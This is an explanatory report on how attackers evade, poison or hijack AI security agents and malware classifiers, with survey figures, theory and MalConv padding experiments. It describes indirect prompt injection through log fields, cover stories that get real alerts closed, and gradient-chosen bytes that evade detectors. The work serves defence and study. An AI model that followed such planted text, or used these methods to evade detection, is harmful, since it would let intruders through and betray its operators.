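# Adversarial testing of AI security agents: how attackers evade or compromise them, and how testing and decision logs check them

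## AI systems in security monitoring and how attackers can target them

Organisations use AI models to help defend their computer systems by scoring files and network traffic, sorting alerts, reviewing code and in some cases responding to attacks. Much of this happens in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. The team works from telemetry, meaning the logs, alerts and other records that computers, networks and security tools produce. There is far more telemetry than people can read, so software has to pick out the suspicious parts. In this report, an AI security agent is any AI system that detects, investigates or responds to attacks, including one that only advises.

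These systems take much of their input from the attackers they are meant to detect. An attacker chooses the wording of a phishing email, the bytes of a malicious file and much of what appears in a web server's log. An attacker who can work out what misleads the system can therefore include it in that input.

### From a log entry to a response

A hypothetical company's public website receives a page request with a long run of odd characters in the address, where a product name would normally appear. The request could be an attempt to make the site's database run a command, or it could come from a badly written search tool.

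When a web server answers a request, it logs the time, the visitor's network address, the page requested, and a short text in which the visitor's browser identifies itself. The time comes from the server's own clock, but the visitor supplies the page address and the browser text and can write anything in them.

A detector then scores the request. The AI system at this stage is usually a classifier, a model trained to label a file, connection or event as malicious or benign. It turns the request into numbers, such as its length, its share of unusual characters and how often the same visitor has sent requests in the past hour, and combines them into a score. If the score is 0.93 and the company has set its threshold at 0.90, the detector raises an alert. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms.

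The alert goes to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects telemetry centrally and lets staff search it. Fixed rules in the SIEM, or a model that groups related events, join alerts that seem to belong together. In this case, the security software on the web server reported an unfamiliar program starting two minutes after the request. The two reports become one alert, which looks much more serious than either did alone. Of the SOC staff surveyed in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% said alerts from software on individual machines trigger a response from their team, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users. Automated detection starts most of the work, but user reports still matter a lot.

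The next step is triage, or deciding which alerts a person must examine and which ones the team can close. An analyst gathers context, such as whether the visitor's address appears on lists of known attackers, whether the company had booked a security test for that night, and whether the unfamiliar program belonged to a software update. A language model can gather and weigh the same material, then label the alert benign, malicious, or unclear and needing human review. Wrongly labeling an alert benign is the most serious mistake, because the alert closes and nobody may look at it again.

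If the verdict is "malicious", the next step is to block the visitor's address, cut the web server off from the rest of the network or disable an account. An analyst can do this by hand, or a fixed script can do it automatically. An AI agent with the right permissions can both choose the measure and carry it out.

### Classifiers, advisers and agents that act

A classifier outputs only a score. It does not take instructions in natural language, and it affects the outside world only through other software that acts on the score, for instance by blocking anything that scores above 0.99.

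A language model that advises analysts can summarise an alert, explain a suspicious command or recommend a next step, and the analyst decides what to do with the answer. The main danger is that the analyst believes a wrong answer.

An agent runs a language model in a loop. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain that a bare model takes one prompt and returns one response, whereas an agent observes the current state, picks an action such as querying a database, carries it out, reasons over the result and repeats the cycle. The damage an agent can do depends on the actions available to it. An agent that can only search logs does damage when others rely on its wrong verdicts. If it can also run commands or change settings, it can take a server offline by mistake or on an attacker's behalf.

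Products do not always fit clearly on one side of this line. A Gartner research note of October 2025, republished by the security vendor Sangfor, uses the name "AI SOC agent" both for products that recommend how to contain an attack and for products that also send the containment commands to other systems. Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026) reports Gartner's complaint that many features sold as "AI agents" are really assistants inside a single product. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and found that academic researchers also use "agent" broadly, for anything from one model with a tool to whole teams of models. They concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

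### Why organisations want automated triage

The case for automation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose an organisation records one million events a day, of which ten are malicious. Its detector finds 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day that gives:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about one in a hundred of the detector's alerts is real, even though its accuracy figures look excellent. In general, if p is the share of events that are malicious, r is recall (the share of real attacks that a system finds) and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events that trigger an alert), the share of alerts that are real is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). When p is one in 100,000, f largely determines that share. Perfect recall would add only one true alert every ten days, while cutting the false-alarm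 rate by a factor of ten would remove 900 false alerts every day. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

The main constraint is analysts' time. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners in which the median time for a thorough investigation was about 45 minutes. At that pace, the 1,010 alerts in the example would occupy some 95 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Some SOCs are that large (22% of those in the survey had teams of more than 100), but 35% had fewer than ten full-time analysts. The average organisation left about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored later turned out to matter. The survey comes from Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem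 look severe. The median organisation in the survey received only about 100 alerts a day. A few very large organisations raise the mean to nearly 1,000, and the worked example resembles those.

Every SOC thus has a false-positive budget, the number of false alarms its analysts have time to examine each day. Suppose the budget is 50, and an AI triage system closes 95% of the false alerts while wrongly closing 5% of the true ones. Analysts now see about 50 false alerts and 9.4 true ones a day, so roughly one in six is real, which is a large improvement. However, the system also closes about one real attack every two days without any person seeing it. The 5% is an average over attacks that nobody designed with the triage system in mind.

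### How widely SOCs use these systems

Crowley's survey, published by the training organisation SANS Institute, is the best of 2026 on this question. It received 444 qualified responses from analysts, administrators and managers who work in security operations centres (SOCs) in the United States, Europe, Asia and Canada. Of these respondents, 79% said that their SOC uses AI or machine-learning tools. This includes only 36% whose SOC had made the tools a defined part of its work, and 43% whose analysts use them without a defined role. The survey question covered every kind of AI, including older classifiers, so the results don't show how many SOCs run agents.

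Underhill (2026), in the trade publication *Agentic Security*, wrote that 84% of security leaders think agents should do first-level SOC work, the initial sorting and checking of alerts, while 36% have agents in production. Both figures come from a survey of 100 people announced in Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026). Strike48's *2026 State of Agentic Security* (2026) describes the respondents as chief information security officers, their deputies and security directors at large and mid-sized organisations. Strike48, a brand of Devo Technology, paid for the survey and sells agents of this kind. The 36% refers to organisations with agents in production "for a single use case", and only 22% of respondents were ready to automate even the most basic first-level tasks. Strike48 gives no sampling method, and even a perfectly random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about nine points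 either way. Crowley's survey also found 36%, but this is a coincidence because the two questions measure different things.

SOCs differ in how much they let AI do on its own. In Kohgadai's survey, 40% of respondents run AI in their SOC. The survey also found that 13% limit the AI to reading and sorting, 44% let it recommend actions for a person to carry out, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions by itself, and 13% also let it carry out medium-risk ones. If those shares refer to the AI users, as the context suggests, about 17% of all respondents have an AI system that sometimes acts on its own. No respondent reported full unsupervised autonomy. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, found that 7% of AI users called their deployment "fully autonomous", but his question covered all types of security AI and allowed for a little oversight.

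Gartner's estimates, as Dropzone AI reports them, are much lower for agents, at 1% to 5% of the market for stand-alone AI SOC agents, compared with 20% to 50% for assistants built into existing products. Part of the gap with Strike48's 36% probably comes from what counts as an agent, because an SOC that built its own, or switched one on in a product it already had, would not count as a buyer of a stand-alone agent. A vendor's article in The Hacker News (2026) cites a survey of roughly 200 SOCs in which the use of AI agents rose 118% in a year, but the article does not give the starting level. Most SOCs probably now have AI somewhere in their workflow, and a minority, perhaps a small one, let it act without human approval.

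### Evasion, poisoning, indirect prompt injection and compromise

The standard vocabulary for attacks on AI comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in March 2025 as AI 100-2 E2025. It sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong results (an integrity violation) or extract information from it. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker fully knows the model and its training data, to "black-box", where the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. "Grey-box" covers everything in between.

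**Evasion** means shaping an attack so that the defending system judges it harmless or misses it. The attacker changes only their own input, such as the web request in the example, and not the model. With white-box knowledge, they can calculate which changes will lower the score most. With black-box access, they can try variants, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries to get past a classifier. Outsiders cannot see a SOC's scores, but they can see whether their connection was blocked. An adaptive attacker uses the result of each attempt to change the next one. These changes are limited because the altered attack must still work. The request must still reach the flaw in the database, and the malicious program must still run. Techniques that freely adjust the pixels of an image therefore do not carry over directly to network traffic or software.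 Defenders find evasion hard to rule out because stronger attacks have broken many of the defences that researchers proposed.

Attackers can evade a language model with a cover story, which is false but plausible context that makes an attack look like authorised work. An example is a note suggesting that the odd requests belong to a planned security test. The cover story doesn't give the model instructions, but adds false evidence, which the model then weighs as it should. This kind of evasion has no real counterpart for classifiers.

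**Poisoning** means corrupting the data, feedback or memory from which a defending system learns. The attacker controls some of that material, and sometimes its labels too. Suppose the company retrains its detector every month on traffic that analysts have closed as benign. An attacker could send harmless requests that share an unusual feature for weeks, so that the next version of the model treats the feature as normal. The attacker needs a fair idea of how the system learns and from what, but does not need the model itself. Poisoning can make a detector worse at everything or make it miss one particular attack. In a backdoor attack, the model misjudges only inputs that carry a pattern the attacker chose, so the attacker must influence both the training data and the later input. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures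 for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

**Indirect prompt injection** means placing text in material that a language model will read, in order to change what the model does. The attacker reaches the model only through a field they control, which somebody else's system later passes to it, such as the browser text in the web log, a file name or a comment in source code. They need to guess that a language model will read the field, and it helps to know roughly what the model's task is. The attack works because instructions and data both reach the model as text, and the model may follow a sentence in a log entry as though it came from its operator. NIST's taxonomy lists the technique under all three of the attacker's aims. In a SOC, the injected text might get an alert closed, stall an investigation or draw confidential records into a reply. The attack does not apply to a pure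 classifier, which has no instructions to override.

**Compromise** means making a defending system act for the attacker, or gaining its credentials or access. One way to do this is through injected text. Another is to exploit an ordinary flaw in the software around the model, which NIST leaves to conventional security taxonomies. The nearest entry to compromise in NIST's own index is "compromising connected resources", which it lists under privacy. The attacker needs a channel into the agent and, to make much use of it, some idea of the agent's tools and permissions. The attacker can then do whatever the agent is allowed to do. This could mean reading the organisation's logs, which are valuable to an intruder, through a read-only agent, or using the defender's own controls through an agent that can disable accounts or change firewall settings.

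Few SOCs measure how well their AI performs even against ordinary attacks. In Bromiley's survey, only 25% of practitioners tracked recall and 17% tracked the false-positive rate. Adversarial testing adds deliberate attempts to fool or hijack the system, so that defenders can find its weaknesses before attackers do. Defenders repeat these tests as the system and the attacks change. A decision log records what an agent read, concluded and did, along with the evidence and reasons it gave. Reviewers can use the log to trace a bad verdict back to the text that caused it, provided the logged reasons are the ones that actually determined the decision.

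## Theoretical reasons why these systems can be evaded

### Evasion as a search

To evade a detector, an attacker has to find a version of the attack that still works and scores below the alarm threshold. The web request in the earlier example scored 0.93 against a threshold of 0.90, so its sender needs a change that takes more than 0.03 off the score and leaves the exploit working. As a formula, the attacker's problem is to

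minimise s(φ(T(z))) over T, subject to T(z) ⊨ Γ

and the attacker can stop as soon as the score falls below θ. The symbols mean:

- z is the original attack, such as a malicious program or a web request.
- T is a change, or a series of changes, that the attacker makes, and T(z) is the altered attack.
- φ is the feature mapping, which turns a file or request into the list of numbers that the classifier works on.
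- s is the classifier's score (higher means more malicious), and θ is the alarm threshold.
- Γ is the set of conditions that the altered attack has to meet, and ⊨ means "satisfies".

This definition simplifies the one in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), which allows any number of classes. In place of s, the paper uses f_t(x) = max h_i(x) − h_t(x), where h_i(x) measures how well the features x fit class i, t is the class the attacker wants, and the maximum is over all the other classes. The classifier picks t when f_t is negative. An attacker who is unsure of the exact boundary can aim for a value well below zero.

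Pierazzi and colleagues sort the conditions in Γ into four kinds. The attacker can make only certain changes, and may be able to add code to a program but not safely remove any. The altered attack must keep its function, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive any cleaning the defender does before scoring, such as deleting code that never runs. Some attacks that seem effective fail the last condition. One earlier method disguised malicious Android apps by declaring extra permissions, which a defender can remove by checking which permissions the app really uses.

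### Why a program is harder to change than its features

Many studies of malware evasion change only a program's numerical features, not the program itself. An attacker who knows the classifier can calculate a change δ such that the features x + δ score as benign. For an image, little work remains after this, because the attacker can set every pixel independently. For malware, the attacker still has to build a working program whose features are x + δ, and the function φ that maps programs to features has no inverse. Many different programs share the same features, and some lists of features match no working program.

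A new function call also needs valid inputs and perhaps an extra software library, and each of these can alter the program's features again. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, η, so the finished program's features are x + δ + η. Suppose the attacker calculates that a call to the phone's calendar would lower an app's score from 0.93 to 0.88. If the call works only with permission to read personal data, and that permission adds 0.04, the finished app scores 0.92 and is still flagged. The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance and has to build the program to find it.

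Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attacker can modify a real object to evade a classifier only if some permitted change to the object's features would evade it. The existence of such a change is sufficient if the attacker can also produce any permitted feature change in a real object. This is roughly true of images but usually false of software, so a test that alters only the feature values can overstate how easily attackers will evade the classifier.

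Still, a harder search is often feasible. The attacker can change the program directly, at random at first, and learn from the scores which kinds of change help. Pierazzi and colleagues instead inserted pieces of harmless Android apps into malicious ones, and needed only minutes per app to evade a well-known classifier.

The conditions in Γ also restrict some inputs much less than others. The part of a web request that exploits the database must keep nearly its exact form, but the browser text usually has no effect on the exploit. If a language model reads that text during triage, the attacker can usually change it freely without breaking the attack.

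### What the undecidability results rule out

No attacker could evade a perfect detector, but researchers showed in the 1980s that no one can build one for programs in general. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) proves this by contradiction. It defines a virus as a program that infects other programs with a copy of itself, possibly altered. Suppose a procedure D could always decide correctly whether a program is a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself and contradicts the result. If D labels it a virus, it infects nothing, and if D labels it harmless, it infects other programs. D is wrong either way, so no such procedure exists. The problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every input. Cohen used the same method to show that no procedure can always tell whether two altered versions of a virus do the same thing.

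*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) presented the theory alongside experiments. *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses* (Adleman, 1988) treated viruses as objects in the general theory of computable functions, where recognising them is also undecidable. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list other undecidable tasks in malware analysis, including deciding whether a program will unpack hidden code and whether it contains behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

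These results do not rule out useful detection. For each detector, Cohen's proof constructs one program that the detector misclassifies, but it does not establish how often the detector errs on the programs people actually send. Cohen pointed out that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus. His example was a virus that marks infected files with the number 1234567 in the first line, so a scanner only has to look for that line. An attacker who knows about the scanner can change the number, and the defender can then update the scanner. Cohen also suggested accepting some false alarms and misses to catch a large number of viruses, as a SOC with a false-positive budget already does.

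Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, adds that the proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states, so in principle a detector could run a program until it stops or repeats a state. In practice this is infeasible, since even 16 kilobytes of memory allow 2^131,072 states, a number with more than 39,000 digits (the essay's figure of 81 digits is wrong). Evans also notes that a defender can change or confine a suspicious program without first classifying it, for instance by letting it write only to temporary copies of files. This theoretical limit does not apply to software that watches a program run and stops harmful actions, but somebody has to define "harmful" in a way that doesn't block useful work.

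Undecidability also limits attackers. No general procedure can confirm that an altered program still does the same thing as the original, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat a program as keeping its function if it passes a set of tests. A program that passes may still be broken in ways the tests don't cover.

### Unusual and malicious are different things

Anomaly detectors learn what normal activity looks like and flag whatever departs from it. They need no examples of attacks, so they seem well suited to catching new ones. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why security teams rarely used these detectors despite a great deal of research. A large part of their answer was that machine learning is much better at recognising things similar to its examples than at recognising something meaningful that is unlike any of them.

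Bayes' rule shows what is missing. For an event x, the SOC wants to know

P(malicious | x) = P(x | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(x)

where P(malicious) is the share of all events that are malicious, P(x | malicious) is how often attacks look like x, and P(x) is how common events like x are overall. A detector that learns only from ordinary traffic estimates little more than P(x). A small P(x) raises suspicion only if attacks produce such events noticeably more often than ordinary work does. When a company runs a new payroll program for the first time, the activity is very rare and has nothing to do with an attack. In contrast, an intruder who logs in with a stolen password during office hours may look completely ordinary.

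False alarms add up quickly because network traffic is so varied. Sommer and Paxson stressed that even basic measures, such as traffic volume and connection length, fluctuate widely from one period to the next. A detector that flags the rarest 0.01% of a million daily events raises 100 alerts every day, even when there is no attack. Analysts then have to work out what each deviation means for the organisation, a problem Sommer and Paxson called a semantic gap.

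An attacker evades an anomaly detector by imitating common behaviour. The detector is designed to accept such behaviour, so the attacker doesn't need to find an unusual blind spot in the model. The attack must still be possible using only steps that look ordinary, but an intruder with valid credentials can often carry out an attack this way.

### Instructions and evidence in the same text

Language models can use context that an anomaly detector lacks, such as whether the payroll team announced a new program. However, they are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection because they receive the operator's instructions and the attacker's text as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text.

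In an SQL injection attack, the attacker types part of a database command into a field meant for something like a product name, and careless software runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the typed value to the database separately, so the database never treats the value as a command. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, argues that language models have no equivalent. Developers can mark some text as data or train a model to give the operator's instructions priority, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC's conclusion that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

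That is an expert judgement about how current models work, and it has not been proved. Models can also separate instructions from data to varying degrees. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines this separation for models that answer a single prompt, and gives a measure of it that researchers can estimate from a model's written outputs alone. A better-trained model may follow fewer planted instructions, which lowers the attacker's chance of success on each attempt but does not bring it to zero. The NCSC therefore recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its authority on their behalf.

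Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could be misled by a cover story, such as the note about a planned security test. If real testers leave such a note in 60% of tests and attackers leave one in 1% of attacks, the note is 60 times as likely to appear in a test as in an attack. Once attackers copy it into 60% of their attacks, it no longer helps distinguish the two. A model that still treats the note as evidence of a test will close a real alert, even though it has followed only its operator's instructions.

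Planted commands and cover stories therefore need different remedies. Keeping instructions separate from data addresses planted commands. The model or analyst has to check a cover story against a record that the attacker cannot edit, such as the company's own schedule of tests. This check fails if the attacker can edit the schedule too.

### A claimed proof that fixed guardrails must fail

In June 2026, NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* reported a much stronger result, a new proof that no finite set of guardrails (the rules and filters that stop an AI system from doing what its owner forbids) can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof is in Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, which appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. Vassilev is also lead author on NIST's taxonomy of attacks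 on AI.

Vassilev first assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy blocks some infinite set of prompts, and a "checker" accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. He then adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to statements of the form "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. For any n, this is true of infinitely many blocked prompts, because only a finite number of algorithms are n bits or shorter.

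Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for some x when n is large. A program could then search all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found a confirmed case, and output that x. This program consists of a fixed part plus about log₂ n bits to write down n, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. But the checker has confirmed that no program that short can output x, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement for large n, even where it is true.

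This argument works for the ideal system, but its conclusion is about the length of programs that output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether the guardrail lets it through. The prompts in the argument are ones that the policy already blocks. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because the theorem applies to it and yet no prompt gets past it. Such a guardrail is useless, but one that accepts only a short list of approved questions can be useful, and a program can check the list without error.

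His version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length, has further problems. One branch of the proof covers the case where the statement about x is false. He counts the checker's failure to confirm the statement as support for the theorem, but a checker should reject false statements. The other branch lets n grow without limit. With a limit of one million tokens, at about four characters each, a prompt holds roughly 32 million bits. A program that prints the prompt is barely longer than that, so the statement is false for any n much above 32 million. The program in the proof also has to contain the policy and the checker. If the guardrail is itself a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, that program is at least 16 billion bits long, and the proof no longer reaches a contradiction.

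Cohen's result supports the narrower claim that no guardrail can sort all prompts correctly if its policy forbids prompts that contain a virus and sets no limit on their length. A guardrail could still avoid every miss by blocking too much, so it faces the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as any other detector. Vassilev also argues informally that language is too ambiguous for a finite set of rules to cover. That may well be true in practice, but comparing the number of rules with the number of prompts can't prove it, since a single rule can cover an unlimited number of prompts.

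Drawing on the paper, NIST sensibly advises defenders to search constantly for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails, and plan for quick recovery when an attack succeeds. Experience with attacks justifies this advice with or without the theorem. The release describes the goal as making new exploits too expensive for attackers, which depends partly on how many attempts they need.

### The chance of success over repeated attempts

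Let p now be the chance that a single attempt gets past the system. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 20, this gives 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A system that stops 95% of attacks is therefore more likely than not to let at least one of 20 through. Reducing p to 1% lowers the probability to 18% for 20 attempts, but it returns to 64% if the attacker can make about 100.

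Real attempts are rarely independent. An adaptive attacker's chance of success, p, rises from one attempt to the next, as in the search methods that Pierazzi and colleagues describe, so the formula understates the danger. The formula can also overstate the danger when repeating an attack does not help. If one system in twenty is open to a certain trick and the rest are immune, the average success rate is 5%, and an attacker who tries the trick 20 times on one system picked at random still succeeds with probability 5%. Experiments that measure success over repeated attempts are therefore more informative than a calculation from a single rate.

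Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. A blocked request may raise an alert, get the sender's address banned or show the defenders which flaw to fix. Let q be the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign in this way. The attacker succeeds at once with probability p, or fails, escapes notice and starts again with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). If p and q stay the same throughout, the chance of ever succeeding, with no limit on the number of attempts, is

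p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p = 5% and q = 10%, the result is about 34%, compared with near certainty if nobody reacts to failures. Raising q to 50% lowers it to just under 10%. A SOC can therefore gain a lot by investigating failed attacks, even if its detector gets no better at stopping each one.

Attackers can avoid this exposure by buying the same security product, or training a similar model, and practising on it in private. They can fail thousands of times and send only the version that worked. Cohen noted in 1984 that a virus can likewise keep its activity below an alarm threshold that its author knows. He suggested a threshold that adapts, so that attackers cannot easily work out its value.

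## Experiments on malware and intrusion classifiers

### How two kinds of malware classifier reach a score

Many security products score a program before it runs so they can block it in time. Some classifiers use the file's raw bytes, and others use a list of facts about its structure. A change to the file that misleads one kind may not affect the other.

Researchers often use MalConv, a neural network for Windows programs, to study classifiers that read raw bytes. Suciu, Coull and Johns describe its design in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018). MalConv reads up to the first two megabytes of a file and represents each byte as eight numbers learned in training. It then divides the file into at most about 4,200 windows of 500 bytes each. Each of 128 filters measures how strongly every window matches a pattern, and the network keeps only each filter's highest value.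 A final layer combines these 128 values into a probability that the file is malicious. At most 128 windows therefore affect the probability, wherever they are in the file.

A structure-based classifier uses ordinary software to parse a file and fill in a fixed list of features. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the public dataset EMBER, which has 2,351 features per file, including the file's size, its number of sections and counts of the text strings inside it. EMBER's standard model, LightGBM, consists of 100 small decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the file has more than five sections, and produces a number. The classifier adds the 100 numbers and converts the sum into a probability.

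### Familiar and unfamiliar software

In the single-author preprint *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026), Canale tested both kinds on 184,103 Windows files. The malware came from a public collection, and the newest 15% of it served as the test set. The benign files came from open-source toolchains, the compilers and other tools that turn source code into a finished program. Canale kept one family of 3,634 benign files out of training, all programs built with Microsoft's MSVC compiler, including copies of Python and PowerShell.

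On familiar toolchains, MalConv detected 99.92% of the malware and LightGBM 99.997%, with thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, MalConv sent 0.09% of benign files from familiar toolchains and 29.9% of those from the unseen toolchain to a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs a suspicious program and records what it does. If one new program in 1,000 is malicious, the sandbox has to run about 0.2% of new programs from familiar toolchains and about 30% of those from the unseen one.

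A stricter threshold does not solve this. MalConv gave 18% of the unfamiliar benign files a score above 0.999, and any threshold high enough to keep false alarms on these files to 1% let all the malware through. LightGBM still found 99.2% of the malware. A newer version of MalConv that reads whole files sent 31% of the unfamiliar files to the sandbox, so the two-megabyte limit was not the cause.

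The likely cause is that the training task was too easy. Canale found that a model using only the counts of each byte value ranked a malicious file above a benign one 99% of the time. Compilers leave patterns in the programs they build, and a network can use these patterns to separate two collections without learning much about malicious behaviour. The near-perfect results therefore partly measure how different the two collections were. The held-out files were all benign, so the experiment shows that unfamiliar tools cause false alarms, but not whether malware built with familiar tools would escape detection.

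Structural features are not always safer. In the macOS training data, 65% of the malware but none of the benign packages were "universal" files, which hold versions of a program for two kinds of processor. A classifier that used only the file header learned this difference and looked excellent in validation. When the share of universal files in new malware dropped to 17%, the classifier ranked files barely better than chance. LightGBM's good result on one unseen Windows toolchain is therefore weak evidence that it would do well on another.

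Enough false alarms can use up a security operations centre's whole budget. Canale applied the classifier's scores to a simulated organisation that installed 300 new benign programs a day. The classifier alone raised 1.6 false alarms a day when the programs were built with familiar toolchains, and 57 a day when they were built with an unfamiliar one.

### Drift and the real false-alarm rate

Software also changes gradually, which researchers call drift. Canale measured it on BODMAS, a timestamped collection of Windows files, by training LightGBM on three months of data and testing it on each of the next eleven months. The threshold stayed fixed at the value that gave a 0.1% false-alarm rate during training. The table shows results for six of the test months, both for this model and for a second version that Canale retrained every month.

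| Month | False alarms, original model | Recall, original model | False alarms, retrained | Recall, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2019 | 0.05% | 97.8% | 0.05% | 97.8% |
| Jan 2020 | 0.35% | 98.5% | 0.34% | 99.1% |
| Feb 2020 | 0.62% | 98.6% | 0.03% | 95.9% |
| May 2020 | 0.05% | 97.6% | 0.08% | 99.2% |
| Jul 2020 | 0.06% | 96.2% | 0.19% | 99.5% |
| Sep 2020 | 0.10% | 96.2% | 0.12% | 99.5% |

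In February, the threshold set to flag 0.1% of benign files flagged 0.62%. An organisation that scores 100,000 benign files a day would have received 620 false alarms instead of 100. The usual summary measure of a classifier, the AUC, is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one. It barely changed, never falling below 0.9986. If the scores of many benign files rise a little, they can cross the threshold and still be lower than nearly all malware scores. Canale therefore recommends monitoring the number of alerts that a threshold produces.

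Recall declined more slowly. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of each month's malware, and the original model detected between 70% and 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% for known families. Retraining helped in the later months, but it did not prevent January's false alarms. In February it reduced false alarms but also lowered recall.

### Evasion by added bytes

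Nobody designed those files to mislead the classifier. The simplest deliberate change is to add bytes after the end of a malicious program. The program works as before because it never uses them, but MalConv reads them if they are within its two-megabyte limit. The added bytes can raise some filters' highest values but cannot lower any, because the original windows are all still there. The attacker therefore has to outweigh the evidence of malware without removing it.

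Canale added bytes to 1,000 malicious files that MalConv had detected. Adding up to 100 KB of random bytes never evaded detection, and adding bytes copied from benign programs did so for at most 1% of files. Only an attacker who had full knowledge of the model and calculated which bytes to add did better, evading MalConv for 2.6% of files with 1 KB of padding and 16.8% with 10 KB.

*Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to evade the malware classifier MalConv by adding bytes to a malicious file. The method starts with random bytes. MalConv represents each byte as eight numbers, and the method uses the gradient to calculate how those numbers would have to change to lower the file's malware score. A byte can take only 256 values, so the method picks one whose numbers lie close to the desired direction. It repeats this for every added byte,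 up to 20 times, and stops when the score falls below 0.5. With 10,000 added bytes, it evaded MalConv for 60% of 200 malicious files, while random bytes had little effect.

The two studies used the same network design but trained it very differently. Kolosnjaji and colleagues trained on half of their 13,195 files. Their model detected only about 85% of ordinary malware and read one million bytes per file instead of two million. They acknowledged that the small dataset and shorter input may have made evasion easier. They also picked their 200 files at random from the test malware, apparently without removing those the model already missed, so around 30 may have needed no padding. They used only files short enough to leave room for the added bytes. If Canale's sample included files longer than two megabytes, padding could not have affected those files' scores.

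Suciu and colleagues found that whether more training data makes MalConv harder to evade depends on the attack. They compared versions of MalConv trained on different amounts of data and added 10,000 bytes to each of 400 malicious files that the version under test had detected. Their gradient attack chose all the added bytes in a single step.

| Files used for training | Random bytes | Bytes from benign files | Bytes chosen in one gradient step |
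|---|---|---|---|
| 8,598 | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| about 900,000 | 0% | 2% | 33% |
| 12.5 million | 0% | 1% | 71% |

With more training data, copying benign bytes worked less often and the one-step attack worked far more often, so dataset size alone does not explain the drop from 60% to 16.8%. Canale's easy training task may have contributed, because a network that confidently separates its two collections gives malware scores very close to 1, and padding then has to lower them further. The cause remains uncertain, and neither percentage is a fixed property of MalConv. Results are much more consistent for attackers who know nothing about the model. Random bytes failed in all of these experiments, and benign bytes rarely worked against the models with the most training data.

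Some attackers can see a model's scores but not its internals. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) tested this kind of attack with a genetic algorithm, which tries many variants and combines the most successful ones. Adding 10,000 bytes reduced the share of malware that one version of MalConv detected from 94.2% to 85.0%. The detection rate stayed almost the same for a defence that scores separate chunks of the file and takes a vote, because the added bytes can affect only a few votes.

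Other attacks change bytes that are already in the file. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) reported that changing a few bytes in header fields that have no effect on the program let most files evade MalConv. When Canale repeated the attack, it worked for 0.1% of files. In Canale's model, the part of the header that the attack edits accounted for only 0.8% of the influence on the score. Two models with the same architecture can therefore rely on different parts of a file, so an attack developed on one may fail against the other.

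### Poisoning the training data

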